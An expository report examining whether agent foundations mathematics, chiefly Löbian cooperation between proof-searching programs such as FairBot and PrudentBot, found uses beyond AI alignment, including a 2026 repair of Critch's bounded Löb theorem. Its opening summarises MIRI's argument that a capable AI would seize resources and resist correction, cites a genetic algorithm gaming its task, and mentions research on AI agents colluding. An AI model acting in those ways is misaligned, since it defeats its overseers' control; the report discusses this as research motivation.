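# Uses of Agent Foundations Mathematics Outside AI Alignment

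## What agent foundations was for, and what would count as unplanned use

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents: how they should reason, decide and model themselves. Most people who work on it are motivated by AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Its first technical agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The field mostly produces formalisms, which are sets of definitions and theorems that turn an informal idea into mathematics. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes its current scope as philosophical clarity and formal accounts of agency, optimization, decision theory, abstraction and other notions that a plan for aligning a very strong AI might need.

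Some of this mathematics concerns subjects that have specialists, such as game theory, logic and causal inference. Have those specialists, or anyone else outside alignment, found a use for it, and if so, did its makers foresee that use? Answering the second question requires knowing what the makers were trying to achieve.

### The problems on the agenda

MIRI's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a machine far more capable than people would by default have reason to take the resources people now use and to resist correction. It adds that testing alone would not show that such a machine was safe, because the machine might find an unforeseen route to its goal once outside the test. The paper cites a genetic algorithm that was given the task of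 making an oscillator and turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal statement of the problem an intelligent system ought to solve before anyone built the system. Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar description of the ideal for general intelligence.

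MIRI's researchers chose problems that were specifically relevant to alignment, that few others were studying, that they could make progress on immediately, and that could not safely be left to AI systems. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, because an active community already worked on it. Their preference for neglected problems led them away from the established questions of neighbouring fields, so later success on those questions would be more surprising than it is for ordinary applied mathematics.

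Four of the topics they settled on matter most here.

The problem of realistic world-models is how to describe an agent that learns about a world it is part of. Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and Marcus Hutter in 2000 had described ideal learners that consider every computable environment. Hutter's agent, AIXI, gives each program $q$ that might be producing its observations a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is outside the world it learns about, and no computer can run it, so it is not among the computable things it considers. A real machine is inside its world and smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) restates much of the agenda around this contrast, using two characters, Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, and Emmy,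 who is part of the environment she wants to change. Emmy cannot hold even one complete description of her world in her head. Many guarantees in learning theory therefore don't apply to her, because they assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses a learner considers.

One problem in decision theory is that, to choose well, an agent must judge what would happen if it took actions that it will not in fact take. A common method conditions on the action, using $P(B \mid A) = P(A \wedge B)/P(A)$. But an agent that knows its own program may be certain that it will not do $A$, in which case $P(A)=0$ and the formula gives $0/0$. Another problem arises when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under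 standard causal reasoning, the agent should defect because its move cannot physically affect the copy's move, even though the two moves must match. Soares and Fallenstein cited as progress a then-recent result by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate on the basis of proofs.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, with one chute for a ball to enter and two for it to leave. Someone may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

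One topic in agent foundations was how an AI could trust a smarter successor, which it might build or become by rewriting itself. MIRI called this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The AI cannot check everything its successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, and the obvious ground is that the successor reasons in the same way and that this way of reasoning is sound. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI cannot use such a system to prove that a successor using the same system reasons soundly.

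### Removing confusion, and how anyone would know

MIRI worked on the problems in this list for the sake of what Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without "accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that the solutions were not meant to tell anyone directly how to build an aligned system, and MIRI did not intend the list as a set of parts for a machine, such as a decision module and a logic module. His example is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 got confused when they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Students today avoid this because later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, developed coherent concepts that could be taught to others. Michael Faraday likewise needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams for what James Clerk Maxwell later put into three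 lines.

Other alignment researchers doubted that this would help. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) report two replies to the case for deconfusion. Rohin Shah argued that too many steps lie between an imprecise theory and a safe machine, and Richard Ngo argued that work on machine learning safety also removes confusion. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the programme of *Embedded Agency* highly speculative, because it needs breakthroughs on old puzzles about self-reference before it can make AI safer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes the growing pessimism of MIRI's own leaders that the work would yield significant results in time. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, though individual researchers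 and small groups have continued the work.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether research has achieved deconfusion. Soares conceded that the evidence for it was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding let anyone do. Experiments do not supply the missing evidence. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, says that he reads mathematics, paces about and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment. He compares this to Alan Turing's work on computation in 1936. The comparison is fair as a description of method, but people trust Turing's definition of computation for reasons that do not yet apply to any newer definition.

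Use by outsiders might supply the missing evidence. John Wentworth comes closest to arguing this in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He says the field is looking for the "True Names" of concepts, meaning mathematical formulations that keep working even when someone tries hard to break them. Suppose an engineer wants the radio noise from a device to reveal nothing about the signals inside. If the two merely have zero correlation, a clever eavesdropper can still exploit subtler statistical patterns, but zero mutual information rules out every pattern. Wentworth adds that such formulations should be easy to recognize because they "show up all over the place".

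He means many instances of one concept, not many users of one theorem, and he regards proof and experiment as the real test. But if a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty captures something real, logicians or economists who have never thought about AI should sometimes run into the same thing and find the definition useful. A commenter on Altair's essay distrusts this kind of inference, arguing that people remember the mathematics that found a use and forget the rest.

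### Four questions for each case

In this report, a formalism shows unplanned fruitfulness when it succeeds on a problem that its founding text (the paper or post that first set it out) was not written to address, and the success depends on the formalism. The ellipse is a familiar example from older mathematics. Greek geometers studied it as a slice through a cone, and in the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses.

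Four questions sort the cases; the examples that go with them are invented.

One test of whether a use was unplanned is whether the founding text predicted it. Suppose a paper on robot planning recommends its main theorem for railway timetables, and a railway adopts the theorem ten years later. That use confirms a forecast and is no surprise. Real texts are seldom so clear. Soares and Fallenstein, for instance, remarked that game theory, probability theory and Bayesian networks all assume reasoners who know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that extending those tools would take a theory of logical uncertainty. They foresaw uses in whole fields but named no particular problem, so a later success in game theory would be less surprising but still unplanned.

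One test of unplanned use is whether it came from people outside the original circle and its funders. If a biologist who has never met anyone at MIRI publishes an application of a MIRI theorem, but the foundation that paid for the theorem also commissioned her paper, the application is weaker evidence than it looks. The circle is small, and different authors may share a sponsor. Even Rice and Manheim's survey of the arguments for and against the agenda received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement, a longtime supporter of work on AI risk.

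Another test is whether the result needed the formalism or could have been proved with an older tool. If an economist uses a new logic of self-referring agents to show that a certain auction has a stable outcome, and a colleague then proves the same thing in one paragraph from a textbook fixed-point theorem, the result didn't need the new logic. But if a formalism leads someone to a result that others later prove more simply, it still deserves credit for the discovery, though not for the proof.

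One test is whether specialists in the receiving field built on the work, since they are the best judges of which problems in their field are worth solving. If an alignment researcher settles a small question in population genetics and posts the proof online, but no geneticist ever extends, corrects or teaches it, the question may not have mattered to anyone in genetics. In 2022, Rice and Manheim wrote that none of the academic disciplines the agenda touches had embraced or fully evaluated the work.

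Only the questions about foresight and need are part of the definition, and a MIRI researcher working alone could in principle satisfy both. Independence and uptake affect how confident we should be that the success was real and that it mattered.

All four questions presuppose that somebody used the formalism, and a mention is easily mistaken for a use. The simplest check is to ask whether the later work's arguments would survive without the formalism. If a paper merely cites it, nothing would change. If an author has borrowed vocabulary, such as calling agents "embedded", they would need another word, but every argument would stand. If an author has used the theorems, or proved new ones from the definitions, a proof would fail. Only this last kind of dependence can count as unplanned use. Claims of influence often don't separate these cases. In a comment under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser post,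 an employee, speaking personally, wrote that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency in the broader AI sphere". That may well be true, but influence on how people discuss agency doesn't establish that they use the mathematics.

### The six cases

Six formalisms are suitable test cases because each has definitions and theorems precise enough for a reader to check whether later work depends on them, and each is closely related to a field with its own specialists.

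- Löbian cooperation: programs that read each other's code and cooperate by proof.
- Logical induction: a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.
- Finite factored sets: a way to infer from statistical patterns which variable came first.
- Causal influence diagrams: graphs that show what an agent has an incentive to know or to influence.
- Infra-Bayesian learning theory: an account of learning when no hypothesis is fully right.
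- Reflective oracles: imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device.

Five of these came from people who worked at MIRI or with its support. Causal influence diagrams did not, and whether they belong to agent foundations is open to dispute. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford developed them for AI safety from the influence diagrams that decision analysts had used since the 1970s and the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Arb Research lists the Causal Incentives Working Group, the main group doing this research, among Google DeepMind's safety teams and not under agent foundations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* uses a broader definition and includes a 2022 DeepMind paper by Zac Kenton and colleagues alongside MIRI's papers as examples of agent foundations. The subject matter fits, since Soares and Fallenstein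 also worried about agents with incentives to manipulate their operators. But the diagrams' origins in Pearl's work fit less well, because Soares and Fallenstein's agenda names his causal reasoning as an example of the unsatisfactory methods that a better theory of decisions would have to replace.

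## Löbian cooperation: how programs that read each other's code can cooperate by proof

MIRI's puzzle about playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself becomes more general and easier to state precisely if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. The opponent's move is then a mathematical question, which a program can try to settle by proof.

Two players each submit a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs either C (cooperate) or D (defect), once. Suppose that both players earn 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and that a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Defecting would be best for a player who could choose only a move, but choosing a different program may also change the opponent's move. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by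 submitting a different program. They had studied such games since the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz named the equilibrium in 2004.

The simplest program that achieves cooperation is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither author gains by switching, because CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then earns at most 0. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

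Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) objected in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that this kind of cooperation is brittle. If someone rewrites one of the CliqueBots in another programming language, the two defect against each other even though they work in the same way. A list of approved opponents would help a little, but a person would have to do all the reasoning in advance. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs try this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Later simulation-based programs avoid the loop by sometimes acting without simulating.

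Barasz and colleagues studied a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs and proofs because both are strings of symbols, which are easy to code as numbers.

FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true things, since it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent does too. The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates. It would be consistent for both to find such a proof and cooperate, but it seems just as consistent for both to find none and defect.

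### Löb's theorem

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 answers this question. For any sentence $\varphi$, let $\Box\varphi$ be the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in PA". This sentence belongs to PA's language, so it can appear in a PA proof. In contrast, $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$ is our own statement, made from outside PA, that PA proves $\varphi$.

One might expect PA to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, since this only says that if $\varphi$ has a proof then it is true. Löb's theorem is that PA proves this implication only in the cases where it proves $\varphi$ anyway:

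$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi.$$

If $\varphi$ is $0=1$, the implication amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself. PA proves that $\psi$ is equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, or in words, "if this sentence has a proof, then $\varphi$".

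1. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, because a proof of $\psi$ converts into a proof of the equivalent sentence.
2. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$, because a proof of an implication and a proof of its premise together give a proof of its conclusion.
3. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, because checking a proof is a calculation that PA can reproduce.
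4. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$, from lines 2 and 3.
5. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi \to \varphi$, from line 4 and the assumption that PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
6. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \psi$, because line 5 is equivalent to $\psi$. It follows that $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box\psi$.
7. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi$, from lines 5 and 6.

Vladimir Slepnev first applied this to FairBot, in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues give a version that doesn't require the two programs to be the same. Call them FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let $A$ be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and $B$ the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

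1. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box A \to B) \wedge (\Box B \to A)$. This comes straight from the code. If there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, FairBot₂ finds it and cooperates, and the same holds the other way round.
2. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box A \wedge \Box B) \to (A \wedge B)$, which joins the two halves of line 1.
3. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box(A \wedge B) \to (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$, because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
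4. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$, from lines 3 and 2.
5. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash A \wedge B$, by Löb's theorem.

So the proofs exist, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The result is cooperation rather than mutual defection, which looked equally possible at the start, because FairBot's code needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The argument uses only what the programs do, so they can be written in different languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, provided those systems share enough for the five lines to hold.

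### PrudentBot, level by level

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, and earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs. The first is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second is a proof in PA+1 (PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent) that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

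The stronger system is needed because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But proving that no such proof exists would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. With the added axiom that PA is consistent, the proof is short.

Barasz and colleagues translated such programs into modal logic, here the logic of the symbol $\Box$, to find out which ones cooperate with each other. One can then work out the outcome of a match by giving every sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. "And", "not" and "if" work in the usual way within a level. The sentence $\Box\varphi$ is true at a level if $\varphi$ is true at every lower level. Every sentence of this form is therefore true at level 0, which has no levels below it. As the levels rise, each sentence settles on one value, and that value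 gives the program's actual move.

For PrudentBot against FairBot, let $P$ be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", $F$ "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot" and $R$ "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". Write $\bot$ for a contradiction, which is false at every level. The code of the programs gives

$$F \leftrightarrow \Box P, \qquad R \leftrightarrow \Box\bot, \qquad P \leftrightarrow \Box F \wedge \Box(\neg\Box\bot \to \neg R).$$

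The formula for $R$ contains $\bot$ because "DefectBot cooperates" is false. The last part of the formula for $P$ represents the search in PA+1, and it means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then FairBot defects against DefectBot".

| Level | $\Box\bot$ | $R$ | $\neg\Box\bot \to \neg R$ | $F$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | false | true | true | true |
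| 2 | false | false | true | true | true |

At level 0, $F$, $R$ and $P$ are true because each is made only of sentences that start with $\Box$. The implication is also true, because its premise $\neg\Box\bot$ is false. At level 1, $\Box\bot$ becomes false because $\bot$ was false at level 0, so $R$ becomes false too. $F$ and $P$ stay true because the sentences inside their boxes were true at level 0. Every later level repeats level 1. PrudentBot and FairBot therefore cooperate, and FairBot defects against DefectBot.

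CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so the implication becomes $\neg\Box\bot \to \bot$, which is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on. PrudentBot's sentence is then true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 on, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. If PrudentBot ran both of its searches in plain PA, it would also defect against FairBot, because the formula for $P$ would contain $\Box\neg R$, and $\neg R$ is already false at level 0. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does these calculations, and it confirmed their results.

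### Programs that must halt

This FairBot is unusable in an actual tournament because, if there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, it searches forever and never makes a move. A bounded version, FairBot$_k$, always halts because it checks only proofs of length at most $k$ and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. But it isn't clear that two such programs can find a proof that they cooperate, because the proof must fit within the limit $k$ while being about programs that search up to that same limit.

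Barasz and colleagues wrote that bounded versions of Löb's theorem "are well-known among logicians", and that with the right parameters all their results would hold for programs that halt. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, had heard the same from several people but had never seen a satisfactory proof. He recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that this made him a little suspicious, since things are sometimes hard to write up because they are false. The logician Pavel Pudlák had proved related results about the lengths of consistency proofs, but they didn't quite apply, because the programs often refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves. Critch worked around this while learning the basics of the field. He posted his proof as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the final version, *A Parametric,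 Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

Write $\Box_m\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of length at most $m$", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. The theorem concerns a computable function $f$ that grows fast enough. In outline:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\bigr), \text{ then for some } \hat{k},\ \ \mathrm{PA} \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k).$$

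To apply the theorem to the game, let $f(k)=k$ and let $p(k)$ be "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with its own copy". If $p(k)$ has a proof of length at most $k$, FairBot$_k$ finds it and cooperates, which makes $p(k)$ true. PA can prove this implication from the code. The theorem then implies that two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate whenever $k$ is above the threshold $\hat{k}$. Critch also showed that the two limits needn't be equal. If each program's limit includes a little extra length to handle the opponent's code, FairBot$_m$ and FairBot$_n$ cooperate for all large enough $m$ and $n$. Löbian cooperation is therefore also possible with limited computing power.

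Five months after the preprint appeared, Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, argued that its theorem might be useless in practice, because $\hat{k}$ could be a non-standard number. The axioms of PA describe the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also fit non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. No set of axioms of this type can rule these elements out. If $\hat{k}$ were one of them, the theorem would guarantee cooperation only for programs with an infinitely long search.

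The objection fails because Stevens's own statement of the theorem begins with "there is a $\hat{k}$" and only then makes claims about what PA proves. So $\hat{k}$ is chosen outside PA, from the ordinary numbers, and enters the PA proof as a numeral, which is a finite string of digits. Non-standard elements have no numerals. Stevens reached his reading by interpreting the entire theorem, including "there is a $\hat{k}$", inside a model. For any ordinary $k$ above $\hat{k}$, PA proves that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with its copy, and if PA proves only true things, the program does cooperate when run on an actual computer. However, $\hat{k}$ could still be impractically large, even though it is finite.

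### A gap in the published proof

The journal's version of Critch's proof had a gap, which became known in July 2026. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, describes how it was found. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, had about 200 pages of open problems that Anthropic's model Fable had produced in one night. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. One problem was to determine how long a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem may have to be, given the length of the proof of its premise. While checking that problem, Sol found the gap and proposed a repair. Critch posted a corrected hypothesis on X on July 28.

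The theorem requires a condition that Levine's final wording of the problem calls "internal domination". A condition of this kind is needed at line 4 of the proof of Löb's theorem, which in the bounded version becomes the claim that if $\psi(k)$ has a short proof, then $p(k)$ has a proof of length at most $f(k)$. The proof of $p(k)$ includes the proof of $\psi(k)$ and a check of that proof, among other pieces, and together they must fit within $f(k)$. Because line 4 is itself a line in a PA proof, PA must also prove that they fit, which it can't do for every function that grows fast enough.

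Stevens quoted the theorem as covering every computable function that "grows sufficiently fast", but the theorem is false with that wording. Let $f(k)$ be $k$ if PA has no proof of $0=1$ of length at most $k$, and $0$ otherwise. This function is computable because there are only finitely many proofs to check for each $k$. If PA is consistent, $f(k)$ equals $k$ for every ordinary number, so it grows exactly as fast as the limit in the game. Let $p(k)$ be the sentence $0=1$. PA can prove that $0=1$ has no proof of length at most $f(k)$, because either there is no such proof up to length $k$, or $f(k)$ is $0$ and no proof is that short. The theorem's premise therefore holds, so the theorem would imply that PA proves $0=1$.

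The function $f$ goes wrong only in non-standard models. Some of these contain an infinitely long "proof" of $0=1$, and $f$ drops to $0$ past that point. Stevens was right to worry about non-standard numbers, but the problem is in $f$, not $\hat{k}$.

Cooperation between two copies of FairBot$_k$ was never in much doubt, because in that case $f(k)$ is $k$, and PA can prove the elementary facts about how $k$ grows. However, Levine does refer to a "repaired cooperation argument", and he lists finding an explicit value of $\hat{k}$ for some particular formal system as an open problem.

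### What the Lean proofs settled

The best assurance that the repaired theorem is right comes from Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. A. M. Berns had already used Lean for the programs of Barasz and colleagues, which have no limits on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper by a group based mainly at ETH Zürich, covered nine programs that do have such limits. According to Levine, its version of Critch's theorem applies to a proof calculus made for the purpose.

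*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) proves the theorem for a more standard system, PA with two extra symbols for the moves C and D, and measures a proof's length by its number of symbols. Critch had assumed that a system can check a proof of length $\ell$ with another proof whose length is at most proportional to $\ell$. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a much looser bound, a polynomial in $\ell$ of degree 16. This bound suffices because the argument only checks proofs that are far shorter than $k$. Two copies of FairBot$_k$ therefore cooperate for all large $k$, with no unproved assumption about the system.

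AI agents built on Anthropic's models wrote most of the formalization, which has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Lean checks the agents' work, so readers don't have to trust them, but readers still need to confirm that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

Duclaux and colleagues also took up questions that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022, including what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is that literature's name for FairBot$_k$. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof, of length at most $k$, that the opponent defects.

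DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every value of $k$, by a symmetry argument. Swapping C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The formal system has an axiom that the symbols for the two moves stand for 0 and 1, but no axiom fixes which is which, so the same swap turns any valid proof into another of equal length. Each proof search therefore succeeds or fails as before, and every move flips. Making the swap in both programs turns DupocBot against CupodBot into CupodBot against DupocBot, which is the same match with the players listed in reverse order. The two programs must therefore play opposite moves, and since DupocBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects.

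This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem. The outcome is still strange, because CupodBot cooperates but DupocBot, which is searching for a proof of that, finds none within its limit. The same symmetry shows that two CupodBots defect against each other when $k$ is large, even though they cooperate by default. However, Critch, Dennis and Russell had asked about a loosely specified extension of PA, while Duclaux and colleagues built their system to treat the two moves alike. If a system favoured one of the symbols, equal lengths would no longer be guaranteed, and the argument would need more work.

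They also refuted a claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell in the 2022 paper that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which never defects. DIMCID is a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect". Once $k$ is large, it defects against everyone. Let $p$ be "DIMCID defects" and $q$ be "the opponent defects". The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "$p$ or $q$". A proof of $p$ would also prove "$p$ or $q$", so DIMCID would defect, making $p$ true. That is the premise of Löb's theorem, so $p$ is provable whoever the opponent is. Critch had described this effect years earlier in a post on IndignationBot, a program that also defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

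PrudentBot was harder. Duclaux and colleagues defined a bounded version in which both searches have the limit $k$, and nobody knows whether two copies of it cooperate. Proving that a proof-searching opponent defects against DefectBot requires proving that the opponent's search finds nothing. Barasz and colleagues did this with the extra axiom in PA+1. In the bounded version, the proof has to fit within $k$. Whether it does depends on the open question of whether a formal system can prove, in about $n$ symbols, that it has no contradiction of length up to $n$. If the proof fits, the two PrudentBots cooperate, and otherwise they defect. A longer limit for the second search might help, but the assurance that everything would carry over "with the right parameters" was premature.

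### Seven years without a correction

That the gap lasted so long is some evidence that logicians didn't work closely with the theorem. Anyone who extended the proof to other systems, or tried it on an unusual function $f$, would have had to rebuild line 4 and would probably have noticed that something was missing. The citation record also suggests little close use, since an April 2024 copy of the journal's page for *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* appears to show only three citing works.

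But there are other explanations. Someone who only needs the case $f(k)=k$ can apply the theorem repeatedly without running into trouble, so the gap is little evidence about that kind of use, or about whether people read the paper. The journal presumably had it refereed, and Stevens read the preprint's statement closely enough to copy out the growth condition before objecting to something else. Most readers also expected the result to be true, which makes it easy to skim a proof. Until recently, checking published proofs line by line took a patient expert. Sol found this gap while checking a list of problems, and nobody knows how many papers of the same age would survive a similar check.

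Judging by the citation count, which seems the better guide, logicians probably made little use of the theorem. Critch had hoped for readers beyond game theory, since his abstract offers the result for "formal verification software or theorem provers". The people who found and repaired the gap came to it through AI safety. Levine was compiling problems for that field, and Duclaux and colleagues had funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project to study collusion between AI agents.

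## What game theorists did with Löbian cooperation

Game theorists were the natural audience for FairBot, because they had spent thirty years studying programs that read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues opened their paper with that history. In the 1980s Ken Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange descriptions of themselves before a game, though he still thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described the program now called CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and proved a general theorem about what programs of this kind can achieve.

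### What matching code could already do

Tennenholtz's theorem identifies the payoffs that players can reach in a program equilibrium. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when that player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the previous section's payoffs, the floor is 0, because a player can always defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate the theorem in these terms in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. The combinations of payoffs that a program equilibrium can produce are exactly those that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, and that give each player at least their floor.

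To build such an equilibrium, all the players submit the same program text. It assigns each player a part, which the program plays if the other texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to their floor, so nobody can gain by submitting something else. The players can secure mutual cooperation this way, or a lopsided deal in which one player always cooperates and earns 0.5 on average, while the other cooperates half the time and earns 2.5. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after an older result about endlessly repeated games, in which the threat of later punishment supports a similar range of payoffs.

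Others extended the theory before MIRI's researchers began working on it. Lance Fortnow proved another folk theorem. Adam Kalai and three colleagues also proved one, with a view to commitments such as legal contracts between human institutions. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz looked for equilibria that are stable even when several players defect together.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and a general theory of it both predated 2014. FairBot's contribution was to let two programs cooperate without having the same text. But this result was less general than Tennenholtz's theorem, which applies to every finite game with any number of players.

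### Simulating the opponent instead of proving things about it

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a much simpler way to get the same robustness. His program, which he calls the $\varepsilon$-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld credits Jessica Taylor, who had earlier sketched essentially the same program for players who can consult a reflective oracle.

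Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and two copies of the program play each other. Each copy has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates its opponent, which follows the same rule and may simulate the first program in turn, and copies the resulting move. This chain of simulations ends with probability 1. It takes nine simulations on average, and the chance of needing more than a hundred is about 1 in 42,000. The last program in the chain cooperates outright and every program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

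Now suppose the opponent is some other program, which cooperates with probability $p$. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. The grounded FairBot cooperates with probability $0.1 + 0.9p$, so the opponent expects to earn

$$3(0.1 + 0.9p) - p = 0.3 + 1.7p.$$

A program that always defects gets 0.3, one that tosses a coin gets 1.15, and one that always cooperates gets 2. The opponent cannot be written to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game, because it receives the same input both times. For other values of $\varepsilon$ the payoff is $3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)p$, so defecting brings no gain if $\varepsilon$ is at most 2/3.

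The argument needs only elementary probability, not Löb's theorem. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He also showed how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round. The grounded FairBot is slightly less safe than FairBot, which never cooperates with a defector. Against a defector, the grounded version cooperates one time in ten and loses 0.1 on average.

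Oesterheld also argued that simulation takes less computing than proof search. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, conceded that trying every string in alphabetical order takes a time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But they pointed out that their theorems hold for any search order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. In that case, however, somebody would have done the programs' reasoning in advance, which was Barasz and colleagues' complaint about lists of approved opponents. A practical version would need to find the proof quickly by itself. Critch and colleagues conjectured that such a version could run on an ordinary computer, and listed building it as an open problem.

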